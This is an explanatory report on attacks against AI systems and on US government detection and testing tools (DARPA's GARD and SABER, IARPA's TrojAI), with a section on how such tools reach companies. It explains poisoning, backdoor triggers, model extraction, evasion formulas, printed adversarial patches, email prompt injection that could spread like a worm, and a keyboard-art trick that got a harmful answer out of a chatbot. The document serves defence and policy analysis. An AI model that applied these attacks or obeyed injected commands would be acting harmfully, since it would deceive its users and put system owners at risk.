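# Government tools for detecting attacks on AI systems and how they reach industry

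## Attacks on AI systems and the routes by which government tools reach industry

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it give wrong answers, put it out of service, or extract information or abilities that its owner means to withhold. Researchers call the study of such attacks adversarial machine learning. Some early work concerned spam filters, and by 2004 researchers had shown that a sender could alter a message to get it past a simple filter. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to alter inputs so that neural networks misclassified them, and the literature has grown quickly since. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

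Some of the work on detecting these attacks happens inside government. As of Schacht's 2010 report to Congress, *Technology Transfer*, the United States had over 700 federal laboratories, and their in-house work took about a third of the federal research budget. But companies build and run most AI systems, so a detector that stays in a laboratory protects few of them. Technology transfer is the process of passing government-funded technology to users outside the agency that paid for it, and it has its own statutes, contracts and customary practices.

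### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and AI for defence

People use the phrase "AI security" for three activities: criminals using AI to attack ordinary computers and their users, security teams using AI to defend ordinary computers, and attackers targeting AI systems themselves. NIST separates the three in its Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines that it issued as a preliminary draft and opened for comment until January 2026, under the headings Thwart (attacks made with AI), Defend (AI used in defence), and Secure (protection of AI systems). Tools for detecting attacks on AI belong under Secure.

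*AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two recent cases of attackers using AI. In February 2026 a low-skilled attacker used commercial AI services to break into devices that had weak passwords and no second login step. In June an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products. Neither operation required the victim to own an AI system. Security teams also use AI, to analyse network traffic and look for flaws in source code.

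The categories overlap because an AI system that guards a network can itself be attacked. Researchers found a way to evade the AI malware detector of the security company Cylance, and others got past Proofpoint's email protection by training a copy of its model and studying the copy. ID.me, a service that verifies identities by face recognition, recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. Some people wore masks or held up pictures of someone else. Others used deepfakes, so their attempts were attacks both on AI and with AI.

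### One model, from data to use

Suppose a company builds an email assistant for its staff. The assistant uses a language model to mark phishing messages, answer questions about old correspondence and draft replies. The model is built and run on machine learning infrastructure, which consists of data stores, training systems, model files, software libraries and serving systems.

The model first learns from web text, in amounts too large for anyone to read. Publishers often distribute a training set as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and put new text there. Tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves is called poisoning. The assistant's phishing filter can also be poisoned if it keeps learning from incoming mail. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail to corrupt its spam filter, and Microsoft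 withdrew its chatbot Tay after users corrupted it in less than 24 hours. Crude poisoning lowers overall accuracy, so routine performance tests usually expose it. Poisoning that changes the answer on only a handful of chosen inputs barely affects average accuracy, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.

Poisoned examples can also plant a trojan, or backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Wendt's 2022 position paper from Sandia National Laboratories, *Counter-Adversarial Machine Learning is a Critical Concern*, describes the best-known demonstration, in which researchers added a small yellow rectangle to pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. The trained classifier tended to misread stop signs that carried the rectangle. In the email assistant, the trigger might be an odd phrase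 that switches off the phishing warning. The company can inherit a trojan even if its own data are clean, since it probably started from a model someone else trained. Researchers have found backdoors that survive both a customer's further training and added safety training.

A trained model is stored in a file, so an intruder with write access to the file store can replace it with a tampered copy, and one with read access can steal it. Stealing the file is one form of model extraction, the copying of a model's abilities or parameters. An attacker can also extract a model by querying it and working backwards from the answers. According to results cited by Vassilev and colleagues, this method cannot copy a model exactly, but Carlini and colleagues used it to recover one layer of the parameters of commercial language models. Attackers often extract a model to prepare for other attacks, which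 they can rehearse in private on a good copy.

When the assistant goes into service, it meets evasion attacks: inputs altered so that a trained model gives a wrong answer. The attacker leaves the model alone and changes only what goes into it, as Farrell (2023), in *Evasion Attacks*, explained in a brief for the Department of Homeland Security. A standard recipe for images, the fast gradient sign method, takes an input *x* with correct label *y* and computes

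x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L measures the model's error. The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction to change each pixel to raise that error, and ε is a step too small for a person to notice. Calculating the gradient requires access to the model's internals, but an attacker without that access can estimate it from the model's answers. Recent methods typically take fewer than 1,000 queries.

Real attackers often use simple edits instead of mathematical methods. Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images. A tool built to detect only the fine noise that gradient methods produce would probably have missed these changes, which is a reason for caution about tools tested only on laboratory attacks.

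The assistant also reads mail from strangers, and a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel. An attacker can therefore hide a command in an email, such as one to forward certain messages to an outside address, and the model may follow it. Hiding instructions in material that a language model reads is called prompt injection, though NIST's taxonomy also uses the term for commands that users type in themselves. An injected command could even tell the assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list, spreading the attack like a computer worm. The danger grows with agents, which are systems that let a model act through tools such as a web browser. Farrell wrote in 2023 that he knew of no large public disclosure of an evasion attack on a language model. Two years later, the NIST taxonomy described current models as highly vulnerable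 to commands typed in by their own users and found no complete protection against hidden commands.

### Why ordinary security software misses these attacks

Ordinary security software, which looks for known malicious code, suspicious logins, unusual traffic and changed files, can also detect some attacks on AI systems, such as the theft or replacement of a model file. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, will show whether a web page has changed since the publisher of a training set listed it. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, accordingly matches layers of security controls to each phase of an AI system's life.

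A mislabelled photograph is still a valid photograph. A trojan consists of numbers in a file that holds millions or billions of them, and a file scanner has no rule for telling which are bad. An evasion input arrives as a normal query, perhaps from a paying customer. A prompt injection is a sentence in English, and an attacker can phrase it in endless ways. In one attack, a chatbot that refused a request containing a forbidden word gave the harmful answer when the word was drawn with keyboard characters. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that scanning model files handles some supply chain risks, but that finding a poisoned model requires new methods.

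Purpose-built detectors also have a poor record. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues got around 13 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Khaddaj and colleagues showed that, even in principle, a defender cannot tell a trojan, or backdoor, from a natural feature of the data without assuming something about the attack. A defender who wrongly assumes, for example, that the trigger is a fixed patch in one corner of the image will miss a trigger that moves.

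Wendt pointed out that spammers and hackers also beat every defence at first, but defenders eventually assembled a toolkit that stops a wide variety of attacks. He expected machine learning to follow the same course and wanted government, universities and industry to start work before attacks became common. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but documented attacks on AI are much scarcer than the real spam available for training spam filters.

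### The base-rate problem

The rarity of attacks causes a second difficulty, which would remain even if attackers never adapted. Suppose the email assistant handles a million queries and 100 of them are attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of harmless queries, would catch 95 attacks but also flag about 10,000 harmless queries.

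- Attacks caught: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Harmless queries flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999
- Share of alerts that are real: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

An analyst who spends five minutes on each alert will work about 840 hours to find 95 attacks, and will quite likely stop reading carefully long before the end.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects break-ins to computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits such a system's performance. The same numbers support his conclusion. If the detector caught every attack, the share of real alerts would rise only to 0.99%. If it still caught 95% but its false positive rate fell to 0.1%, the share would rise to 8.7%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless query in 10,500.

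Operators cannot ignore the alerts, since the detector would then be useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes this dilemma in network security and proposes waiting-time policies, which are rules for when to respond, instead of acting on every signal. Operators can also run a second check on whatever the first detector flags. If the second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first detector's, about 90 true alerts and 100 false ones would remain. This independence is hard to achieve because two detectors trained on similar data tend to fail on the same inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that detectors built on language models may fail together with the models they monitor.

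A detector's usefulness depends heavily on where it is placed. About 2% of the 4,600 phishing samples that Apruzzese and colleagues examined were adversarial. The share was that high because the system had already set aside everything it was sure of. The hypothetical detector would raise about 140 alerts on those samples, and two thirds of them would be real attacks. False alarms are also easier to manage when checking stored models than when checking live traffic. A company that screens 1,000 downloaded models, one of which has a trojan, would get about ten false alarms at a 1% false positive rate, few enough to investigate by hand. A detector's reported accuracy is therefore of little use without its false positive rate and an estimate of how common attacks are at the point of use.

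### The statutes and the routes

Congress laid the foundations of the American technology transfer system in 1980. According to the summaries in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Federal Technology Transfer Legislation and Policy* (2026), the Stevenson-Wydler Technology Innovation Act required federal laboratories to participate actively in technical cooperation, set aside part of their budgets for technology transfer and open an office to coordinate it. The Bayh-Dole Act of the same year let small businesses, universities and non-profit organisations take title to inventions made with federal money. It was meant to use patent ownership as an incentive for private development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Bayh-Dole Act* (2012). The government keeps march-in rights, which let it make the owner license others if, for example, the owner takes no effective steps to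 put the invention to use.

The Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 introduced the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and a company do joint research. The act covered laboratories run by the government itself, and a 1989 law extended CRADAs to laboratories that contractors run for the government, such as Sandia.

A government tool, or the knowledge behind it, can reach a company by at least seven routes, including patents and CRADAs, on very different terms.

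| Route | Who owns the result | Who maintains it | What the recipient owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source release | The authors or their employer; normally nobody in the US if federal employees wrote it | The original team while funding lasts, then whoever volunteers | Compliance with the licence, which may ask only that users keep its notices; no fee |
| Patent or software licence | The government, or the contractor or university that holds title | Usually the licensee, for its own product | Any agreed fees or royalties; for federally owned inventions, a development plan and reports on use |
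| CRADA | Normally each side owns what its own staff invent | Whichever side the agreement names, often the company | Staff, money, equipment or other resources, and a free licence back to the government |
| Handover to another agency | The government | The receiving agency | The agency takes on the upkeep; companies owe nothing, and get nothing until it passes the tool on |
| Free service | The agency keeps the tool | The agency | No fee, but consent to whatever access or monitoring the service needs |
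| Published guidance | Normally nobody in the US, if federal employees wrote it | The agency, through new editions | Nothing, where the guidance is voluntary |
| Shared intelligence | The originator, who sets limits on passing it on | The sender, through updates | Respect for those limits, and sometimes information in return |

Two of the rows list no owner because works of the federal government have no copyright protection in the United States. Contractors and universities write much of the software that agencies pay for, and they do hold copyright. They can release the code under an open-source licence, as was done with Armory, test software from a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Open-source software is free to use, but its users usually cannot demand repairs or any other support.

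Licences carry more duties. An applicant for rights to a federally owned invention must give the agency a plan for developing or marketing it, and must normally agree to manufacture in the United States any products it will sell there. For an exclusive licence, the company must also commit to achieving practical use within a reasonable time, and the agency must give 15 days' public notice. The agency can cancel the licence if the company fails to put the invention to use. Contractor-run laboratories such as Oak Ridge, which has licensed a tool of its own, often hold title themselves and negotiate their own terms. The statutory duties concern getting an invention into use and don't oblige anyone to keep it current, which is a problem for a detector because it loses value as attackers learn to evade it.

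In a CRADA the laboratory may contribute staff, equipment or intellectual property, but it may not give the company money. The company may choose an exclusive licence, within a field agreed in advance, to inventions that laboratory employees make under the agreement. The government keeps an irrevocable right to use those inventions worldwide. The laboratory must protect its partner's trade secrets, and it can keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years, or 30 in special cases. These terms attract companies, but a firm outside the agreement may wait years to learn how a new detector works or how often it fails.

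Handovers to another agency usually happen when a research programme ends. Officials use the term "transition" when a programme's product passes to an agency or company that will maintain and use it. The patent statute lets one agency transfer custody of an invention to another, but the transfer does not include funding.

Services, guidance and intelligence reach industry without any transfer of ownership. NIST's taxonomy is typical guidance, free to read and without legal force. Intelligence usually takes the form of threat indicators, which are technical details, such as an address, a file fingerprint or an attack pattern, that help others recognise an attack. Many companies exchange these indicators through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body set up for the purpose, and Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to protect companies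 that share them. However, several experts whom GAO consulted for its November 2026 report named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders who use AI.

### What classification and export control hold back

Agencies may not give classified material to people without clearance. The CRADA statute requires laboratories to safeguard classified information and sensitive unclassified information that the law protects, and Bayh-Dole does not require disclosure of intelligence sources or methods. The code may be the least secret part of a detection tool, so an agency could publish it but withhold the captured attacks it used to tune the detector, its alert thresholds, or its evidence about who is attacking. A company would then have a working detector but know little about how to configure it.

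Export controls restrict even material that is not secret. The two main sets of US rules are the State Department's, which cover military items and related technical data, and the Commerce Department's, which cover goods and software with both civilian and military uses. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so a company with an international engineering team may have to limit who opens a tool or apply for a licence first. Software and research that an agency has lawfully published mostly fall outside these rules, which gives laboratories a practical reason to prefer open release once the agency has cleared it.

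Attackers can download an openly released detector as easily as defenders can. The attacker in the June 2026 case used AI agents to test malware against security products, and others could test attacks on AI systems against a public detector in the same way. Keeping the detector secret makes such testing harder, but it also excludes independent researchers who might find a weakness before attackers do.

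## DARPA's GARD programme and the test software it released

DARPA announced the research programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in February 2019 and ended it in 2024. It has made the programme's main software and data available for anyone to download. Most of this material is used to measure how badly a model performs under attack, so that the model's owner can judge whether to deploy it.

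DARPA complained in 2019 that existing defences were too narrow because they were built against particular attacks and failed when tested against others. *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019) set GARD three aims: a theory of what makes a model defensible, defences that work against many kinds of attack, and a testbed for measuring them in realistic scenarios. Hava Siegelmann, the programme manager at the launch, wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived". She compared the defence she hoped for to an immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one. Researchers would start with images and move on to video, audio and systems that combine several sensors.

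### Evasion as a search for the worst case

GARD's researchers worked mainly on evasion attacks, which have a precise definition. Take a model *f*, an input *x* with correct label *y*, and a measure *L* of the model's error. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the error most while staying within a size limit ε:

δ* = argmax L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For images, ‖δ‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel. In a patch attack, the attacker may change pixels by any amount, but only inside a small area. To get one particular wrong answer y′, an attacker minimises L(f(x + δ), y′) instead.

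A simple linear model shows why small changes can do so much damage. Suppose a malware detector takes 1,000 measurements of a file, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. A positive score means "malicious", and a certain malicious file scores 5. The attacker lowers every measurement that has a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every measurement that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each shift takes 0.006 off the score, and there are 1,000 of them:

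- Change in score: −(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.06) = −6
- New score: 5 − 6 = −1

The detector now passes the file as harmless. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by only about 0.2 (0.006 × √1,000). A model can cope well with ordinary noise and still fail against a deliberate attack. The attack's effect also grows with the number of inputs. With 100 measurements instead of 1,000, the same attack would move the score by only 0.6, whereas a photograph has millions of pixel values to alter.

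For a linear model, the worst change can be calculated exactly. Neural networks are too complicated for that, so attack programs search for a bad change, which may not be the worst. One standard method, projected gradient descent, takes a series of small steps that raise the error and trims the total change back to the permitted size after each step. If the search misses the worst change, the model looks more robust than it is.

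### The release of December 2021

DARPA (2021) published four resources at once. Two Six Technologies, a defence contractor, built the Armory testbed. IBM supplied the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a Python library of attacks and defences. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the government, made a set of photographs called APRICOT. Google Research contributed "test dummies", defences its researchers already knew to be broken. Newcomers can practise on them and learn how a defence that looks sound can fail. DARPA's *GARD* page also lists the University of Chicago as a contributor but does not attribute a component to it.

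IBM started ART in 2018 and gave it to the Linux Foundation in 2020, according to VentureBeat. GARD then paid for more attacks, data sets and evaluation methods, and "made it better", programme manager Bruce Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*. So a company created ART, and public money improved it before other companies received it.

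Draper, a computer vision researcher, had taken over GARD shortly before the work began. In a 2023 podcast, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 6*, he said that ART is for developers who want to build a robust model, while Armory is for people who test a finished one, whether their own organisation built it or bought it. Among GARD's roughly 15 partners, universities wrote most of the algorithms and companies did most of the work on testing.

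He gave two reasons for giving everything away. Cryptographers had found that their systems improved when outsiders were free to attack them, and he wanted the same for AI. He also pointed out that an enemy could paralyse a city by making privately owned self-driving cars crash, without attacking any military system. He thought companies had not done more themselves because most of their AI products at the time, such as film recommenders, were not safety-critical.

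ART's MIT licence requires companies that use the software to keep its copyright notice, but not to report what they test or find. DARPA therefore has no systematic way of learning whether the tools helped.

### An Armory evaluation, step by step

A tester writes a configuration file that names the model, the data, the attack, the defence and the measurements. Armory reads the file and starts a container, a closed software environment with fixed versions of everything the test needs, so that someone else can repeat the run. All attacks and defences follow ART's format, so the tester can swap one for another without rewriting the rest.

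One of the evaluations that Two Six published concerns a model that finds objects in overhead images. It runs as follows.

1. The tester chooses a scenario, which fixes the system under attack and the attacker's aim. Armory's *Scenarios* describes this one as an attempt to disable object detection with a digital attack that the attacker prepares in advance.
2. Armory loads a detector called Faster R-CNN and 100 images from xView, a data set with 62 classes of object.
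3. It runs the detector on the unaltered images. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a detector for finding the objects and for not reporting ones that are absent. The detector gets 0.284.
4. An attack from ART then searches for the most damaging pattern inside a square of 50 by 50 pixels. The images are between 300 and 500 pixels wide, so the square covers 3% of an image at most. The score falls to 0.142.
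5. The tester adds a defence and repeats both runs. Here the defence is JPEG compression, which throws away fine detail in the hope of throwing away the attack with it. The detector now scores 0.232 on clean images and 0.139 under attack.

Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) gives results for two attacks and three patch sizes. All scores below are for images under attack.

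| Attack | Patch width in pixels | No defence | With compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked PGD | 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 |
| Masked PGD | 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 |

Compression helped in only two of the six cases, and it lowered the score on clean images by 18%. The test used only 100 images, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. A seller could mislead a buyer by reporting only how much an attack lowers each detector's score. In the 50-pixel test, the attack lowered the undefended detector's score by 0.142 and the defended one's by 0.093. The drop was about a third smaller with the defence only because the defended detector started from a lower score, and it did no better under attack. A buyer therefore needs both detectors' scores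 with and without the attack, all of which Armory reports.

Armory's *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation* reports another test, of a model that sorts land into 17 climate zones using both radar and optical images. The model classified 58.3% of 1,000 examples correctly. Accuracy fell to zero when the attacker altered a patch covering 5% of the image in the data from either sensor alone, so the second sensor did not protect the model against this attack. Accuracy stayed at zero with compression.

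Other scenarios cover speaker identification, speech recognition and the tracking of pedestrians in simulated street video. In one variant of the speech test, the attacker tries to reverse the meaning of a sentence while changing few of its words, which an ordinary count of wrong words would barely register. Armory also tests filters that remove poisoned training examples. It compares each filter with one that discards examples at random and with a perfect one that discards exactly the poisoned examples, so the tester can see how much of the possible benefit the filter achieves. (Finding triggers in a finished model was the business of a separate programme, TrojAI.)

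An Armory run produces a file of scores. GARD's software helps with decisions before deployment, such as whether to reject a supplier's model or pay for a more robust one. NIST's test platform, Dioptra, serves a similar purpose. Armory does not monitor a model in service or alert anyone to an attack. ART does contain some methods for flagging altered inputs at run time, as IBM Research's *A Unified Framework for Generative AI Safety* mentions, but a company that wants a live alarm must build them into its own service, set the thresholds and handle false positives.

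### APRICOT's printed patches

Most research on evasion alters digital images directly. An attacker in the street has to print something and place it in front of a camera, without controlling the light, distance or angle. MITRE's researchers built a data set to study how well attacks work under these conditions. *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the first public data set of physical adversarial patches photographed in ordinary surroundings.

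The patches make a detector report an object that is not there. A driver would see a colourful square on the road, while the car's software might see another car and brake. To make patches that work from many positions, the team solved

p̂ = argmin E[L(f(t(x, p)), y′)]

where *p* is the patch, *x* a background image, *y′* the object that the attacker wants the detector to report, and *t* a random choice of position, size and rotation. E stands for the average over many backgrounds and many such choices. The team made patches for ten kinds of object, in two shapes, against three detectors, which gives 60. They printed them ten inches across. In the summer of 2019, 20 volunteers photographed them with mobile phones in public places and produced 1,011 pictures.

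The table shows how often a patch fooled the detector it was meant for, first when the researchers pasted it into an image digitally and then in the photographs.

| Detector | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed | Any false object, digital | Any false object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

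Printing and photographing the patches weakened them considerably. But the comparison exaggerates the loss, because the digital patches covered between 5% and 25% of the image and the photographed ones only about 2%. Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than a tenth of the image produced the intended object in 7% of digital tests and 15% of photographs, though false detections of any kind still fell from 80% to 41%. Attackers seldom have a copy of the model they want to fool, so the results for patches designed against a different detector also matter. In photographs, these patches produced the intended object between 0% and 14% of the time and some false object between 15% and 39% of the time, so an attacker who only wants to cause confusion has a much easier task than one who needs a specific mistake.

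MITRE also tried to detect the patches. Its best detector, trained on ordinary images with patches pasted in, found about 98% of the photographed patches and reached an average precision of 0.94. A control version trained on squares of random noise did almost as well. Both had probably learned to detect bright colours and busy textures, and most of the mistakes were on colourful, textured objects. Braunegg and colleagues expected that a clever attacker could evade the detector. The high precision is also a poor guide to the false positive rate in practice, because every photograph in the test contained a patch and almost no street scene does. Methods that need no examples of attacks also had problems. One looked for regions that a model of natural images could not reproduce accurately, and it wrongly flagged foliage.

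Other researchers have built on the data. *Segment and Complete* (2021) tested a patch-removal defence on the photographs and added exact outlines of the patches, which MITRE had marked only with boxes.

Testers cannot redesign a printed patch after seeing a new defence, which seriously limits its use as a test. A later data set, Dynamic APRICOT, instead provides more than 1,000 pictures of green screens in 15 scenes, with records of the lighting. A tester can insert a new patch for each defence and make it look as if it had been there when the picture was taken.

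### Adaptive attacks and the programme's answer

Published defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks. This is the main criticism of the whole field, and it affects test software as much as the defences. A defence can get the same high score in Armory whether it protects the model or the attack program failed to find a damaging change that exists. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey written from the defender's point of view, describes tests without adaptive attacks as being of "very limited utility", but lists ART among the libraries that can help researchers simulate adaptive attackers.

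*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), in which Tramèr and colleagues re-tested 13 defences, is strong evidence for the criticism. The designers of these defences had published their own robustness tests. Tramèr's team studied each paper and its code, then developed attacks tailored to each defence. They reported on every defence they had originally selected, so they did not pick out the failures afterwards. They added that many of the techniques may still have some merit.

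A shared library of known attacks makes results comparable, but it also gives designers a fixed target to tune their defences against. Armory lets users add new attacks, and some of its scenarios call for adaptive ones, but someone with the right skills still has to write them. Google's test dummies were meant to train such people, and they may be among the more durable parts of the release because the skill carries over to new kinds of model.

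Draper accepted much of the criticism. He told the Open Source Initiative that he did not think any one defence could be "perfect forever", and that ordinary computer security had never had one either. His answer was to distribute better defences quickly. If developers build on ART, a researcher who finds a better defence can add it to the library, and everyone can download it immediately. He also admitted that practice was ahead of theory. Cryptographers can relate the length of a key to the security it provides, but nobody has an equivalent for AI models. This weakens his comparison with cryptography, where openness works partly because experts agree on what counts as a break and how hard it should be to achieve.

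The goal DARPA announced for GARD in 2019 was to guarantee that models could not be deceived. By 2023, the programme's manager hoped, more modestly, to supply the best defences then available and replace them as they failed.

NIST noted in 2025 that there was no complete protection against hidden commands, which supports the modest version, as does more recent work. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model that protects AI web agents from prompt injection. The paper argues that training on a fixed set of attacks is not enough, because real attackers watch how a guard behaves and rewrite their prompts. It therefore adds a training stage in which an automated attacker keeps producing new injections and the guard learns from those that get past it. This improves on testing against adaptive attacks only after training, but the basic uncertainty remains, because a human attacker may think of something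 that the automated one did not.

### Upkeep after DARPA's money ended

Draper's answer depends on someone keeping the tools up to date. DARPA usually withdraws once a programme has had an impact, and he hoped that IBM, Two Six and a community of volunteers would continue the work. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025.

In March 2024 Matt Turek, a deputy director at DARPA, announced that the agency had passed some of GARD's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the Defense Department. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he explained that the office could adapt the open-source versions to military needs. This was a transition in the technical sense, and the office had a place for the software in its Joint AI Test Infrastructure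 Capability (JATIC), a suite of tools for testing military AI.

IBM worked with JATIC to produce HEART, the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. It contains only some of ART's methods. IBM added more guidance for users, a front end for people who write little code, and common interfaces that let HEART work with the other JATIC tools. *DATAWorks*, a page on a presentation about testing AI against attack, lists drones and surveillance among the intended uses. Like ART, HEART is open source, so a company can use the military edition if it prefers a smaller and better documented package.

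Armory fared less well. Two Six issued its last major version in October 2023, followed by two small fixes, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed*. The company then moved to a successor, Armory-library, funded by DARPA and an Army contract for JATIC, and planned to archive the original in 2024. Armory's *Getting Started* tutorial for the successor lists support for only image classification and object detection, whereas the original also tested speech, video and poisoning. The tutorial also has question marks where an explanation and a piece of code should be. A company that adopted Armory for its speech tests in 2022 would probably have to maintain those tests itself.

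ART has done better. Version 1.20.0 added a new measure of robustness and support for recent versions of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, and another update followed in July 2025. In May 2026 NIST's *CVE-2026-31229 Detail* (2026) recorded a security flaw in an optional ART component, which could run an attacker's code when it loaded a tampered model file. The flaw matters even though the component is optional, because people use ART to examine models they do not yet trust. The affected versions include the July 2025 update, which was still the latest release in June 2026.

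It is hard to tell how many companies benefit from ART. By June 2026 users had downloaded it 1.9 million times, including about 27,700 times in the previous 30 days, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. That count includes automated systems that fetch a new copy for every test, and it does not separate companies from students. More than a third of the downloads in the latest quarter were of older versions, although the strategy relies on everyone adopting the newest defences quickly. LF AI & Data, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts ART, promoted it to "graduated" status and cited large-scale adoption. However, the foundation is not a neutral judge of a project it hosts, and the contributors and adopters named in its announcement include IBM, DARPA, Two Six and Intel, which were all involved in GARD. ART clearly has users, but there is very little public evidence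 that it has kept a weak model off the market or stopped an attack on a company.

### SABER and tests on real vehicles

GARD also left open whether attacks that work in a laboratory would work in the field. Even in APRICOT, volunteers photographed the patches and the detectors ran later on a researcher's computer. DARPA says on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI systems on the battlefield therefore "remain largely unknown".

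DARPA's SABER programme (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) pays for a red team, a group with permission to attack a system to expose its weaknesses. In a series of exercises under battlefield conditions, the team tests autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) gives the programme's length as 24 months. Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work will run into 2027.

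The exercises are harder for the attacker than Armory's scenarios. The vehicles carry several sensors, such as cameras with laser ranging or thermal imaging, and DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells applicants that the attacking team must consider effects on more than one sensor. The team will receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attack depends on inside knowledge. It can also combine attacks on the AI with conventional hacking. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme manager, regards such combinations as the least explored danger.

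Industry will probably get less from SABER than it got from GARD. DARPA wants SABER to give the Defense Department a permanent red-teaming process. The most useful results will describe how to defeat particular military vehicles, and the department has good reason to keep those results secret.

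## IARPA's TrojAI programme and the detection of hidden triggers in models

A company that downloads a trained model can run all of GARD's evasion tests on it and still miss a trojan, because the test inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a separate programme for this problem, in February 2019. The agency asked researchers for software that estimates, with little or no training data, the probability that a finished model contains a trojan.

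IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a model that distinguishes soldiers from civilians by their clothing. An attacker could train it to classify anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian, and the model's owner would notice nothing until someone wore the patch. Checking the training data might prevent this, but buyers seldom have the data.

Work on TrojAI started in 2020, and the research teams finished in December 2024. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods and results in detail.

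### How the contest worked

Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the research teams, which included several universities. NIST, the independent tester, trained models in batches, with trojans in about half of the models, and used each batch for one round of the contest. By the end, the testers had made 19,264 models.

For the early rounds, they made images by placing a traffic sign on a street scene. They planted trojans as in the stop sign demonstration, using a coloured polygon as the trigger. They also put the polygon on other kinds of sign but labelled those correctly, so that the model learned to misread one kind of sign rather than react to any polygon. Some triggers worked only in a certain position or colour. Others were filters that tinted the whole image, which defeated detectors built to look for a small patch.

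NIST published part of each batch, with the answers, so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the rest on its own computers because researchers might otherwise have examined the models by hand, and the programme's goal was automatic tools. Teams submitted their detectors as software containers, and NIST ran them on the hidden models without an internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Outside teams could also enter. Teams could submit about every 12 hours and might gradually have tuned their detectors to the hidden test set, so NIST kept a separate holdout set to check for this.

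The rounds began with image classifiers in June 2020. They moved on to language tasks (such as judging the sentiment of a review) in 2021, object detectors in 2022, malware detectors and game-playing agents in 2022 and 2023, and large language models in 2024. NIST also gave the teams fewer training models, with 1,000 in the first round and 12 in the first large language model round. The smaller set is closer to the position of a buyer who has one suspect model and little to compare it with.

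### The pass mark and the scores

A detector estimates the probability that each model contains a trojan. NIST first scored these estimates by cross-entropy. If *q* is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer, the penalty for that model is −ln *q*. The score is the average penalty over all models, so lower is better. According to NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a detector had to score below 0.3465, which is half of ln 2.

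- Guessing, with *q* = 0.5 every time: −ln 0.5 = ln 2 ≈ 0.693
- Pass mark: −ln *q* = ½ ln 2, so *q* = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

A detector that always gave the right answer a probability of 0.71 would therefore barely pass. But cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily, so a detector that is right about 92 models in 100 and always reports 99% certainty scores 0.378 and fails. If it reported 80% certainty instead, it would score 0.334 and pass.

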